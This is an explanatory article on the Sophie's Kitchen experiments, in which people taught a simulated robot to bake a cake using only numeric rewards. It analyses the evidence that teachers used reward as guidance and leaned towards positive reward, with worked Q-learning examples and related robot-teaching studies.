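# Positive bias and guidance in human reward: what the Sophie's Kitchen studies found

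## What was Sophie's Kitchen, and which assumption did it test?

Sophie's Kitchen was a computer game in which people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Andrea Thomaz, Cynthia Breazeal and their colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built it to study how ordinary people would teach a machine, and they published results from it between 2005 and 2008. Players could only send Sophie rewards, which were numbers between -1 and 1. They could not give it orders or move it around the kitchen. A standard learning program used the numbers to learn which actions led to the most reward.

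A program of this kind is designed on the assumption that a reward evaluates what the learner has just done and means the same thing throughout training. The researchers tested whether this holds for rewards from a person, and to a large extent it did not. Players sent mostly positive rewards, used some of them to suggest what the robot should do next, and changed how they taught as they watched it learn. The question still matters because later systems also collect people's evaluations and treat them as a reward to maximise.

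### Reinforcement learning

Sophie's program used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. At any moment the learner is in a state, which is a full description of its situation. In the kitchen, a state records where Sophie is facing, where each object is, and what the bowl and the tray contain. The learner picks an action, such as lifting the bowl, which takes it to a new state. It also receives a reward, a single number, and aims to get as much total reward as possible over time.

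Researchers call the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state its policy. A new learner has no basis for preferring any action, so it tries actions more or less at random, which is known as exploration. The fullest account of the game is Thomaz's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, which points out how much depends on whoever writes the reward. The learner pursues only reward, so defining the reward amounts to defining the task. In Sophie's Kitchen, a person used a mouse to define much of the reward.

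Rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them. Lifting the bowl is worth doing only because the cake will need a bowl many steps later. The learner therefore needs to estimate an action's long-run value. Sophie used Q-learning, which keeps one such estimate, called a Q-value, for every pair of state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Sophie's was 0.75, so a reward one step away counted for three quarters of its full value, and a reward ten steps away for less than 6%.

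After each action, the learner corrects one Q-value:

Q[s,a] ← Q[s,a] + α(r + γ max Q[s′,a′] − Q[s,a])

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it ended up in. The term max Q[s′,a′] is the highest Q-value of any action available in s′. The learning rate α, which was 0.3 in the game, sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new evidence.

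Suppose, for example, that Sophie is facing the shelf and its Q-value for lifting the bowl is 0.2. It lifts the bowl, the trainer sends a reward of 0.5, and the best action in the new state has a Q-value of 0.4. From this step, the learner estimates that lifting the bowl is worth 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is 0.6 more than the old estimate. It raises the Q-value by three tenths of that difference, or 0.18, to 0.38.

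If the trainer had sent nothing, the evidence would have been 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the Q-value would have risen only to 0.23. It would still have risen because the action led to a promising state. In this way, value spreads backwards one step at a time, from good states to the actions that lead to them.

The reward r changes the Q-value of action a, which the learner has already carried out. The formula gives the trainer no way to reward an action the learner is about to take. If a trainer sees Sophie turn towards the spoon and sends a reward in the hope that it will pick the spoon up, the update raises the value of the turn.

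### Handing the reward to a person

Reinforcement learning on real robots takes a long time, rewards tend to be rare, and a robot that explores at random can damage itself. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal cite these difficulties in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* as reasons to have people help. A person watching the robot can comment on every step without first writing a reward function.

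Several groups had already built systems along these lines. Bruce Blumberg and colleagues made a virtual dog that a person could teach by clicker training, an animal-training technique in which a click marks the moment the animal does the right thing. Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues applied clicker training to a robot. Cobot, a software agent that Charles Isbell and colleagues placed in an online chat community, learned from rewards and punishments that its users gave it. According to Thomaz's survey of the field, the systems modelled on animal training relied on a positive signal for completing a task, while systems like Cobot let people send positive or negative reward whenever they liked. Sophie's Kitchen took the same approach as Cobot.

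The systems' designers all assumed that human reward was interchangeable with reward from the environment, and that people gave it only as feedback on what the learner had already done. The Sophie's Kitchen studies tested this assumption.

The assumption is plausible, because people asked to mark a robot's moves as good or bad may well do just that, one move at a time. But it also requires their rewards to work like a reward function written by a programmer, which is normally fixed and symmetrical. Fixed means that the same action in the same state earns the same number on the first attempt and on the thousandth. Symmetrical means that a reward of -0.5 has the opposite effect to a reward of 0.5 and carries no further message. Thomaz and colleagues argue that both properties are in doubt when a person gives the reward. A teacher can lose interest, send a reward to encourage the robot after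 a bad run, or reward a move before the robot has made it.

The program would still run if people broke this assumption, because Q-learning updates on any number it receives as r, whatever the sender meant by it. A learner might even succeed with a teacher who constantly breaks the assumption, only more slowly than it could have. So a working system is weak evidence that its designers understood their users. Testing the assumption required watching people teach and comparing what they meant by each reward with how the algorithm used it. According to Thomaz, most earlier work on human input to machine learning had not included everyday people in its tests.

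### The rules of the kitchen

The kitchen held five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The shelf, table and oven formed a ring around the robot, and Sophie itself counted as a fourth location for any object it was holding. The flour, eggs and spoon had only one state each. The bowl could be empty or contain flour, eggs, both, or the mixed batter, and the tray could be empty, full of batter or baked.

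Sophie could take four kinds of action: turn left or right to the next location, pick up an object there, put down what it was holding, or use what it was holding on another object. It could hold only one object at a time. The same action in the same state always led to the same new state.

Thomaz and colleagues put the number of possible states in this small world at roughly 10,000, with 2 to 7 actions available in each. At the start, Sophie faced a shelf that held all five objects, so it could turn left, turn right or pick up any of the five. When it faced an empty table with empty hands, it could only turn left or right.

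The accounts differ on how Sophie chose among these actions. In the algorithm Thomaz gives for the first study, the learner picks at random, with the odds weighted by the Q-values. Thomaz and colleagues' article describes a greedier rule, in which the learner picks at random only among actions whose Q-values are within a set margin of the best. Sophie explored under both rules, but the choice of rule would have affected how erratic the robot looked to its teachers, who had little else to go on.

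Some rewards came from the game rather than the player. Certain mistakes, such as putting the eggs or the spoon in the oven, were disasters, which brought a reward of -1, ended the attempt and returned everything to the shelf. Finishing the cake brought a positive reward and also started a new attempt. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an early article with the same title as the thesis, Thomaz and Breazeal also describe a reward of -0.04 in every state short of the goal, which they included to favour short routes to the cake.

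Thomaz writes out one successful cake in full, and it takes 28 actions. It begins like this:

1. Sophie picks up the bowl from the shelf, turns right to the table and puts the bowl down.
2. It turns left to the shelf, picks up the flour and turns right to the table again.
3. It uses the flour on the bowl, which now contains flour, and puts the flour down.
4. It goes back for the eggs and does the same with them, so that the bowl contains both.

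Sophie makes a third trip to fetch the spoon, which turns the contents of the bowl into batter. Sophie then brings the tray to the table, transfers the batter from the bowl to the tray, and carries the tray to the oven. Many other sequences also end in a cake, such as adding the eggs before the flour.

Baking the cake takes 28 actions, so the last comes 27 steps after the first. With a discount factor of 0.75, a reward of 1 for the finished cake is worth about 0.0004 when Sophie reaches for the bowl at the start. The penalties along the way, discounted at the same rate, add up to about -0.16. The game's own rewards therefore gave Sophie almost no reason to begin. Any rewards that could make the early steps look worthwhile had to come from the player.

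### The first study

Eighteen people took part in the first study. The researchers recruited them by email from the campus community and had them play in the laboratory, where training took around half an hour. The consent form described the study only as research into machine learning for computer games, so players were not told that the researchers were studying how they used reward.

Each player read a page of instructions before starting. It listed the overall steps of the recipe: put the flour and eggs in the bowl, mix them with the spoon, put the batter in the tray, and put the tray in the oven. It explained that Sophie did not know how to do this, had "a mind of its own", and would start by guessing. It also said that players could neither tell Sophie what to do nor carry out any action themselves, and that "you're only allowed to give Sophie feedback by using the mouse".

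To send a reward, a player clicked on the picture of the kitchen and a bar appeared. Dragging the mouse up made the bar greener, for a positive message, and dragging it down made it redder, for a negative one. Letting go of the button sent the reward, and the player could adjust the bar until then. The game paused briefly after each action, partly to leave time for a response, and then carried on whether or not the player had responded. Thomaz and colleagues note that if a player sent two rewards within one cycle, the learner registered only the later one.

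Players could also click on a particular object to send an object-specific reward, and much of the evidence depends on this feature. According to the instructions, clicking an object told Sophie that the message was about that object, while clicking anywhere else made it about "everything in general". The learner ignored the choice of object and treated both kinds of reward identically, so an object-specific reward of 0.5 went into the update as 0.5. The researchers included the option to measure which things people had in mind, because they expected people to prefer commenting on particular things in the kitchen over rating the whole state.

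This design recorded intentions that a number alone would have hidden. But the instructions implied that the object mattered, so players who believed them were using a control that did less than they thought. Their use of it is good evidence of what they wanted to convey, but poorer evidence of how people would behave with a control that worked as described.

Players trained Sophie until they had had enough or thought the robot was ready, then pressed a button to finish. The experimenter then tested whether it could bake the cake alone, and players' pay depended partly on the result. Thomaz reports $5 for taking part and up to $10 more for performance, while both articles give a total between $5 and $10. Either way, players had a reason to teach as well as they could, so any odd pattern in their rewards is harder to attribute to carelessness.

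The game logged and timestamped every action, state change, reward, disaster and success. For object-specific rewards, it also logged the object. Afterwards the players filled in a questionnaire and talked informally with an experimenter. Thomaz describes these conversations as unprompted, with no set questions, but Thomaz and Breazeal report what people answered when asked about their object-specific rewards, so someone must have asked at least some of them. The interviews help explain the logs, but without fixed questions they can't show reliably how many players held a particular view.

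The players were not all novices, although they are sometimes described in the articles as "untrained subjects" or "everyday" users. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Such a wide spread suggests a mixture of complete beginners and people who knew the field well. This does not obviously weaken the test. Someone who knows how reinforcement learning works should be more likely than a beginner to give reward in the way the algorithm was designed to handle, so including experts should have made the assumption look more accurate than it is. Thomaz does not report the experts' rewards separately, so this can't be checked.

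The MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page says that 17 of the 18 players taught Sophie the task. However, a software fault on the first day interrupted four players, and Thomaz and colleagues restrict some of their analyses to the 13 people who finished the complete task. One failure and four interruptions would account for the other five, but then it is unclear in what sense the four interrupted players had succeeded. Thomaz and colleagues kept those four in the analyses of overall reward behaviour because they had already spent a good while training the robot.

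All 18 participants played the same version of the game with the same instructions. The study's logs are detailed enough to show clearly how people use a single reward channel when they have nothing else. But because there was no comparison group, the study gives much weaker evidence about why they used the channel as they did.

### Later versions of the game

The team later changed the game in four ways, each prompted by something in the first study. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) describe a version with a separate control for guidance, meaning messages about what the learner should do or attend to next. This paper is separate from the one they wrote with Hoffman, which has the same main title. The undo version drew on the idea, from Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, that a negative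 reward is a message about what should happen next as well as a judgment of what has just happened.

The guidance study took place in the laboratory and used the game's full kitchen. For the gaze and undo studies, the researchers put the game online and removed the bowl and spoon, so the flour and eggs went straight into the tray and training took 5 to 15 minutes.

| Version | What it changed |
|---|---|
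| Guidance | A right-click on an object drew a yellow square around it, and Sophie then chose at random among the actions involving that object. Object-specific rewards were gone. |
| Gaze | Players could still send guidance. Before acting, Sophie also looked for one second at the object of each action it rated at or near the top. |
| Motivation | Players got a separate control for general encouragement or discouragement. The learner still treated these messages as ordinary reward. |
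| Undo | After a reward below -0.25, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. |

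## How do we know that teachers used reward to point at the next action?

Many players in the first study used their single control for guidance as well as feedback. They sent anticipatory rewards, meant for something Sophie had not done yet. The evidence comes from the game's logs of object-specific rewards and from what players told the experimenter afterwards.

A general reward doesn't show whether the player meant it for Sophie's last action or her next one. If a player sends 0.5 just after Sophie turns to the shelf, the log looks the same whether the player approved of the turn or hoped she would now pick up the bowl. A click on a particular object gives some clue to which the player meant.

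### Rewards for objects that Sophie had not just used

If players had used object-specific rewards purely as feedback, each reward should have been about the object Sophie had just used. For example, a player who liked the way Sophie picked up the flour should have clicked on the flour. Thomaz and colleagues found that for 8 of the 18 players, less than half of the object-specific rewards were about the object Sophie had just used.

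This counts against the idea that players only gave feedback on the last action, but it doesn't show that they were looking ahead. Some of the mismatched rewards may simply have been late. Someone who wanted to praise Sophie's use of the eggs might have clicked on them after Sophie had moved on to the spoon. Other players may have been rewarding a turn, which involves no object, and so clicked on whichever object made the turn seem sensible.

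The measure can also miss guidance. Sophie often acts on the same object several times in a row. For example, it picks up the flour, uses it on the bowl and puts it down. A click on the flour after the first step could be praise for picking it up or a request to use it, but the measure counts it as feedback either way. The number of players who gave guidance could therefore be higher or lower than 8.

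### The empty bowl

The researchers also looked for a situation in which a reward could not be about the past. They chose moments when Sophie was facing the shelf and the empty bowl or tray was on it. Both objects start there empty, and the recipe requires Sophie to take them down and fill them, and never to put them back empty. So a player who clicks on the empty bowl and sends a positive reward can't be praising Sophie for anything she did with the bowl. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that such a reward could only be guidance, meaning that the player wanted Sophie to pick the bowl up.

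The researchers could not use rewards given to the flour, eggs or spoon as evidence in the same way. Thomaz explains that some players had Sophie put things away after using them, so a reward for flour on the shelf might have been praise for tidying up.

Of the 18 players, 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Well over half of the players gave a large share of their bowl and tray rewards at those times.

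The argument for the test is sound, but Thomaz and colleagues word it too strongly when they write that an empty bowl or tray on the shelf would not be part of any desired sequence. In the 28-action cake described earlier, the tray stays empty on the shelf for the first 19 actions and Sophie turns back to face it four times, so this situation is normal in a good run. The argument holds because Sophie has done nothing to the tray by then, so a reward aimed at it is unlikely to be about a past action.

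Two other explanations are still possible. Sophie might pick up the bowl while exploring and put it straight back, and a late click meant for the pick-up would then land on an empty bowl on the shelf. That could explain an occasional reward, but it needs the same coincidence every time, so it does not explain well a pattern found in more than half of the players. Alternatively, a player might approve of the turn towards the shelf and click on the bowl to show why. That reward would be feedback on the turn, but the player would also be thinking about what Sophie should do next, and the learner does not use that information.

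The interviews support the view that teachers used reward to guide Sophie's next action. Thomaz describes three kinds of answer to questions about object-specific rewards. Some people had used them to show which object Sophie should or should not attend to or use next. Others had tried to do this but felt it "didn't seem to be working". The rest had not understood what these rewards would mean to Sophie. Neither Thomaz nor Thomaz and colleagues report how many people gave each answer.

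None of the three answers describes ordinary feedback on the object Sophie had just used, yet 10 of the 18 players gave at least half of their object-specific rewards to that object. The summary of the interviews may leave out players who were giving ordinary feedback, or some of the clicks that looked like feedback may have been guidance about an object Sophie was already holding. Either way, the interviews make it much more believable that the clicks on empty bowls were requests.

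### What a misread reward costs

Suppose that Sophie has turned from the shelf to the table without picking anything up, and has just turned back. All five objects are still on the shelf, and every Q-value is zero. The player wants Sophie to pick up the bowl, so clicks on it and sends a reward of 0.8. The learner applies the reward to the last action, which was the turn:

Q[facing the table, turn to the shelf] ← 0 + 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.24

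The turn gains 0.24 and picking up the bowl gains nothing. Sophie now has seven actions to choose from, and all of them still have a Q-value of zero. It therefore has a one in seven chance of picking up the bowl, just as it would if the player had sent nothing. (The game's own reward of -0.04 would reduce the gain to 0.228, but it would not help Sophie to find the bowl.)

If Sophie happens to turn back to the table, it reaches a state whose best action, turning to the shelf, is now worth 0.24. The value of turning away from the shelf then rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.054, even if the player sends no further reward. The player asked for the bowl, but the learner has so far raised the values of turning towards the shelf and turning away from it.

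If the learner had applied the reward to picking up the bowl, that action would have had a Q-value of 0.24 while the other six stayed at zero. Sophie would then have picked up the bowl straight away under the greedier of the two rules for choosing actions, provided the margin for near-best actions was below 0.24.

The mistake need not ruin the training. Sophie has to face the shelf to reach the bowl, so the turn deserved some credit. If the player sends another 0.8 when Sophie eventually picks up the bowl, that action will gain 0.24 too. The main drawback is that the hint has no effect when it could have saved Sophie from guessing. A player who keeps sending hints will also keep adding value to whatever Sophie did just before each one.

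### How much the first study can show

The logs record a reward's target only if the player clicked on an object. Players varied greatly in how often they did this, and many later stopped. We don't know what they meant by their general rewards. Some may have used them to encourage a step they hoped to see, while others may have kept them for feedback and used object rewards for guidance. So we can't tell from the study what share of all human reward was anticipatory.

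The wording of the instructions may also have encouraged guidance. Thomaz and colleagues stress that people gave guidance even though the instructions clearly described the messages as feedback. But the instructions also explained a click on an object as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", which fits the object Sophie should use next at least as well as the one it has just used. Players could not give orders, so clicking on an object was also the closest they could come to pointing. If the instructions had described the click as a comment on the object Sophie had just used, fewer people might have used it for guidance. The study is therefore better evidence that people wanted to guide Sophie than that they would turn any reward signal into guidance.

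The figure of 15 out of 18 includes anyone who rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf even once in half an hour. Well over half of the players did it for a substantial percentage of their bowl and tray rewards, which makes stray clicks a less likely explanation. But a player who gave only four bowl and tray rewards could reach 50% with two stray clicks.

Even so, most players tried at least once to direct Sophie with a control meant for feedback, and more than half of them probably did so deliberately. This is enough to reject the assumption that people's rewards concern only past actions, but not to estimate how much worse a learner would do with teachers who had only a plain reward button.

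### Reacting to what a robot intends

Some of the best support from outside the Sophie's Kitchen studies comes from work with Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) report that people they had asked for feedback sometimes gave it for actions that had not yet happened. They noticed this during informal tests of TAMER, a method for learning from human reward, and cite the Sophie's Kitchen work as an earlier report of the same behavior. They give no counts, and their observation isn't fully independent because Breazeal took part in both projects.

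They suggest that people infer what a robot intends and respond to that. Their examples are a child walking towards a dangerous street and a dog inching towards a steak. Most people would call out sharply, although neither has done anything wrong yet.

Knox and colleagues changed the learner to make use of such reactions. While Nexi carried out one action, it spoke the name of the next one it planned, such as "left" or "right". The trainer already had two buttons for approving or disapproving of the robot's current behaviour, and the researchers added two more for the announced action. If the trainer pressed one of the new buttons, the learner stored the reward with the planned action and the state in which Nexi expected to take it. The learner then combined the rewards for past and intended actions into one set of training data, which it used to predict how much reward each action would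 bring.

Feedback on intentions lets a robot learn to avoid a harmful action without ever carrying it out. It can save time even when no danger is involved, because Nexi took a long time to undo a bad move. The 2012 work was a prototype, though, and Knox and colleagues expected this feedback to help but had not yet compared training with and without it.

Nexi's extra buttons would have solved only part of the problem in the kitchen, because they let a player react to a planned action but not suggest a different one. If Sophie had announced that it was about to pick up the bowl, a reward of 0.8 would have gone to the right action. But if it had announced the flour, a player who wanted the bowl could only have disapproved and waited for a better plan.

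The first version of Sophie gave few signs of what it would do next other than the direction it was facing, so many of the clicks on empty bowls were probably suggestions for its next action. The MIT Media Lab's later summary describes guidance as encouragement for future actions that seem likely, which is closer to what Knox and colleagues observed. The empty-bowl test did not measure whether players thought Sophie was about to pick up the bowl.

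### Measuring when people respond

A later experiment measured how seeing a robot's plan changes when teachers give feedback. Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, had 23 people teach the humanoid robot iCub to choose balls in a set order. The teachers gave continuous feedback from -100 to 100 with a joystick. In one session, the robot only pointed at each ball it chose. In the other, it also showed facial expressions, looked at the ball before pointing, and sometimes moved its hand hesitantly before it pointed.

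When the robot only pointed, feedback began on average halfway through the pointing movement, but when it looked at the ball first, feedback began during the look, before the robot started to point. The sessions differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gaze. But joystick use changed sharply when the robot looked at a ball, whether or not it had hesitated beforehand. A learner that treated pointing as the start of an action would have credited some of this feedback to the robot's previous action.

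People also gave negative feedback while the robot's hand hovered uncertainly, before it indicated a ball. Matarese and Sciutti suggest that these people had noticed the robot needed help. If so, a learner that treated joystick feedback as reward would have received a penalty when the teacher was responding to its uncertainty. Matarese, Sciutti and Rea give a fuller account of the work in *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*. They report that they found a reliable time window in which to collect feedback as reward, and that uncertain movements sometimes led people to misread what the robot was about to do.

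People may look ahead even when nobody has asked them to teach. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi that earned them money for picking up passengers and lost them money for crashing. Two of the researchers marked when each facial or head gesture began, without seeing what the taxi was doing. Gestures were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before one of these events and 3.6 seconds after it.

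This is weaker evidence of anticipation than it seems, because a gesture shortly before one event may have been a late response to the previous one. Frowns and nods were most closely linked to events about a second and a half earlier. When Cui and colleagues searched for the model that best predicted rewards from people's reactions, the best one used only reactions from the event onwards. The search used a small set of recordings, and earlier reactions may well have contained useful information.

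Designers of later systems have mostly worried about late feedback. According to *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey of the field, a common solution is to assume a delay and apply each reward to earlier steps. Knox, Stone and Breazeal's *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* used this method with the robot Nexi. The trainer had only two reward buttons, and the learner assigned each press to behaviour from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. Knox was the only trainer, so we can't tell from this project what untrained people would do. The timing could still go wrong, because Nexi took a moment to start moving after it changed action, and rewards could be assigned to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that the trainer had time to respond to what was visible.

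Correcting for delay makes an anticipatory reward harder to use. In the kitchen example, the player sent a reward of 0.8 after Sophie had turned away from the shelf and back again. The player meant it for her next action. If the learner had moved the reward back by one step, the 0.24 would have gone to the turn away from the shelf, two actions before the intended one.

Recent studies of people physically taking over from a robot suggest that no single shift in time would work for everyone. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it fitted shapes into holes. They could take hold of the arm at any time, either when it was failing or when they expected it to fail. Whether the arm was heading straight for the hole helped to predict when someone would step in, but its distance from the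 hole did not. This suggests that people were judging where the movement would lead, yet many of them waited until near the end. The same group had earlier found that people stepped in sooner, sometimes without need, when the robot seemed more competent.

These corrections were much easier to interpret than rewards. Someone who moves the arm to the correct hole shows the robot where to go, whereas a reward of 0.8 doesn't. But as with rewards, we still have to work out which part of the robot's behaviour prompted the person to step in.

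Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied what happens when people step in late. Suppose a robot drifts off its path and its supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot can learn to avoid trees, but it may not learn to stay on the path. In the experiments, which included simulated driving, learners did worse overall with late interventions than with prompt ones. Some delays came from slow reactions, but sometimes the supervisor saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the learner would recover.

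Zhu and colleagues look for the cause of an intervention across a longer stretch of earlier behaviour. They also need a rough estimate of how much error the supervisor had tolerated before stepping in, which they can't get from the timing alone. In the experiments with human supervisors, they asked the supervisors for this estimate.

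## Why were most of the rewards positive?

In the first study, Thomaz found that, on average, 69.8% of a player's rewards to Sophie were positive. Sophie treated all of these as feedback on its actions, including any that players sent just to be encouraging.

Suppose Sophie turns away from the shelf with nothing in its hands. The player knows this doesn't help, but sends a reward of 0.3 to be kind because Sophie has had a bad run. If every Q-value is still zero, the value of turning away rises by 0.09, which is the learning rate of 0.3 times the reward of 0.3. The same reward would have had the same effect if the player had meant it as approval of the turn.

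Most players already favoured positive reward in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues found this by counting each player's positive and negative rewards in that quarter. They had first thought that 69.8% of the rewards were positive because Sophie improved with training, which would give players more to praise towards the end and raise the average for the whole session.

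Results from a later version of the game suggest that Sophie had achieved little by then. When people trained the ordinary learner online, Sophie baked its first cake after 209 actions on average, and the average session lasted 256. The online kitchen was also simpler than the one in the first study. If the first study went similarly, most players would have been well past the first quarter of the session before they saw a cake. Sophie's improvement can't explain the early praise, although it may have added to the later praise.

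The 69.8% is an average across players, and not all of them gave mostly positive rewards. It also doesn't reflect the size of the rewards. Someone who sends 70 rewards of 0.3 and 30 of -0.7 has given 70% positive rewards, but their rewards sum to zero. Neither Thomaz nor Thomaz and colleagues give the average size of positive and negative rewards. So we know that players sent positive rewards more often, but not whether the total reward was skewed to the same degree.

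### What would an unbiased teacher have done?

Calling this a bias implies that players gave more praise than they should have. An even split would be the right comparison only if half of Sophie's actions deserved praise, and the researchers don't report what share did. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary, positive rewards were more likely across all situations combined. But a teacher who sees more good moves than bad ones will give mostly positive rewards without being lenient.

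The share of good moves also depends on how strict the teacher is. Sophie has seven possible actions at the start, and a player who wants it to fetch the bowl first will approve of only one, or 14%. But the recipe needs all five objects, so a more relaxed player might approve of picking up any of them, which makes five of the seven actions good, or 71%. If Sophie chose at random, the relaxed player would give about the same share of positive rewards as the average player in the study. The starting state is only one of roughly 10,000 and the match is a coincidence, but the example shows that the right baseline can't be assumed.

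A fair teacher who judges each move by whether it brings the cake closer could send mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter, to a robot that had learned nothing. If Sophie gets nowhere by wandering, its steps forward and backward roughly cancel out, and the teacher would send about as many negative rewards as positive ones. But a disaster can undo many useful moves at once. Suppose Sophie makes ten useful moves and then puts the eggs in the oven, which returns everything to the shelf. The teacher has sent ten positive rewards and one negative, so 91% were positive, yet Sophie is back where it started.

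Players also left some actions unrewarded, sending an average of 0.77 rewards per action. If they never sent more than one reward for the same action, 100 actions would have received 54 positive rewards, 23 negative rewards and 23 non-responses. If a player used silence as mild disapproval, their feedback would have been split almost evenly between approval and disapproval.

A fairer measure of bias compares praise with the opportunities for it. Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008), in *The carrot and the stick*, used such a measure in a game where participants and their partners named or counted objects in pictures. The researchers fixed the partner's error rate at 20% or 40%. Participants could give the partner plus points after a correct answer and minus points after a wrong one. The researchers then divided the number of praises by the number of correct answers, and the number of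 punishments by the number of wrong answers.

This correction makes a large difference. Someone who responded to every answer without favouring praise would give 80% praise at the lower error rate and 60% at the higher one. The figure for Sophie's players falls between the two.

Researchers could make the same correction in Sophie's Kitchen, because every action has a predictable result and there are few enough states for a computer to find the shortest route to a cake from each one. They could then use the logs to check how often players rewarded moves that shortened the route and punished moves that lengthened it. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the 69.8% was bias, but at least part of it probably was, because some players said they preferred positive feedback.

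### Reasons to prefer praise

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players fell into an ordinary way of teaching and treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement. Players may also have felt bad about sending negative rewards. Breazeal (2009), in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, also favours encouragement, pointing out that the bias was there from the beginning, when the robot was still doing many things wrong. This timing rules out the robot's improvement as the cause, but it fits the other explanations just as well.

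Thomaz and colleagues note that people treated Sophie socially even though the researchers had not given the robot any behaviour designed to encourage this. The instructions may have encouraged it instead, since they gave the robot a name and told players that it had a mind of its own and would see the colour and size of each message. Players who read this had some reason to think that a large red bar might discourage the robot.

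Several players told the experimenter that they thought positive feedback would be better for learning. Someone who believes this might praise good moves and ignore bad ones as a teaching method, without any concern for the robot's feelings.

Research on human learners gives this belief some support, at least for beginners. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) studied feedback on learning a language, supporting environmental causes and using consumer products, and found that novices sought and responded to positive feedback, while experts sought and responded to negative feedback. They link this to motivation, because positive feedback made novices more committed. Sophie was a novice too, but a Q-learning program has no commitment to strengthen. A reward of -0.5 moves a Q-value as far as a reward of 0.5 does, provided both put the new evidence equally far from the old estimate.

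Praise can still be the quicker way to teach such a program. Suppose Sophie has seven actions to choose from, only one is right, and all have a Q-value of zero. If Sophie chooses the right one and the player sends 0.8, that action's value rises to 0.24, the highest of the seven. If Sophie chooses a wrong one and the player sends -0.8, the other six actions remain tied at zero. The next time Sophie is in the same state, its chance of choosing correctly has risen only from one in seven to one in six, even under the greedier rule. So players who trusted praise may have been right, though not because it kept Sophie motivated.

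Guidance could also have raised the share of positive rewards. A player can direct Sophie to the bowl with one positive click, whereas warning her off everything else would take several negative ones. Many players clicked on objects early in training and later stopped, so these requests were probably most common in the same period that Thomaz and colleagues used to rule out Sophie's improvement as the cause. Some of the early positive rewards may therefore have been requests rather than praise. Thomaz and colleagues treat guidance and positive bias as separate findings and don't report the share of positive rewards with the likely requests left out.

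Another explanation they offer is that negative rewards seemed to have no effect. Suppose Sophie picks up the spoon too early and the player sends -0.8. The Q-value of picking up the spoon falls from zero to -0.24. But Sophie is now in a different state, holding the spoon, and the Q-values there have not changed, so it is no more likely to put the spoon down than it was before the penalty. The player will see the penalty's effect only if Sophie returns to the earlier state and chooses something else.

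Positive rewards take effect with the same delay, but people are less likely to notice it. After praise, a player expects Sophie to carry on, and it does in some way. After a penalty, the player expects it to stop or correct itself. If Sophie turns to the table with the spoon still in its hand, it seems to be ignoring the player, who may then stop giving negative rewards.

If this happened, players should have started with a more even mix of positive and negative rewards, then sent fewer negative ones as they lost faith in them. The first-quarter counts can't show whether they did, because a quarter of a session was seven or eight minutes, long enough for someone to try negative rewards and give up on them. A count of each player's first few rewards would have been a better test.

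### Giving encouragement its own control

Thomaz and colleagues tested the encouragement explanation by adding a motivation channel, which they meant to separate comments on a particular action, such as "That was good!", from general support, such as "Doing good Sophie!". If players had been using ordinary rewards to cheer the robot on, they could now use the new channel instead, and the remaining rewards should have been less positive.

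Thomaz and Breazeal published the results in *Teachable Robots*, a 2008 journal article. In a summary of the article, MacQuarrie (2012) reports that the new control let players reward the robot directly rather than its general surroundings, and that this evened out the positive and negative rewards. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect and the number of players behind it remain unclear.

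The result supports the idea that players gave positive rewards to encourage Sophie, rather than because they believed praise was a good way to teach. Players who thought Sophie learned best from praise for good moves would have had no reason to move that praise to a motivation control. The result also counts against the idea that players held back negative rewards because Sophie ignored them, since a motivation control would not make her respond to penalties.

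It is unclear from MacQuarrie's description whether positive and negative messages became more even only among the ordinary rewards or across both controls together. The encouragement explanation predicts the first. For example, a player who used to send 70 positive and 30 negative rewards might now send 40 of the positive ones through the motivation control. The ordinary rewards would then be 50% positive, but 70% of all the messages would still be positive. If the messages became even across both controls, players must have praised less or punished more overall, and encouragement alone would not explain why.

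Adding the motivation control may also have changed what players thought the ordinary reward control was for. People with separate controls for general encouragement and feedback are likely to use the feedback control more strictly. That would make positive and negative rewards more balanced even among players who had never felt a need to encourage the robot. Researchers could separate these effects by giving another group the same explanation of what ordinary rewards are for but no motivation control.

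### Negative reward as a request to go back

The undo study began with the idea that people use negative rewards to communicate more than they do with positive ones. According to Thomaz, people give a positive reward to tell the learner that what it did was good. They give a negative reward to tell it that its last action was bad and that its next actions should correct the bad situation it is now in. Standard Q-learning uses only the judgment of the last action.

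The counts show only that people gave positive rewards more often than negative ones. Thomaz takes this bias as clear evidence that people mean different things by the two kinds of reward, but that doesn't follow. A teacher could send 70 positive and 30 negative rewards and mean only "good" and "bad". This interpretation is a reasonable hypothesis about how people correct others, but the first study did not test it.

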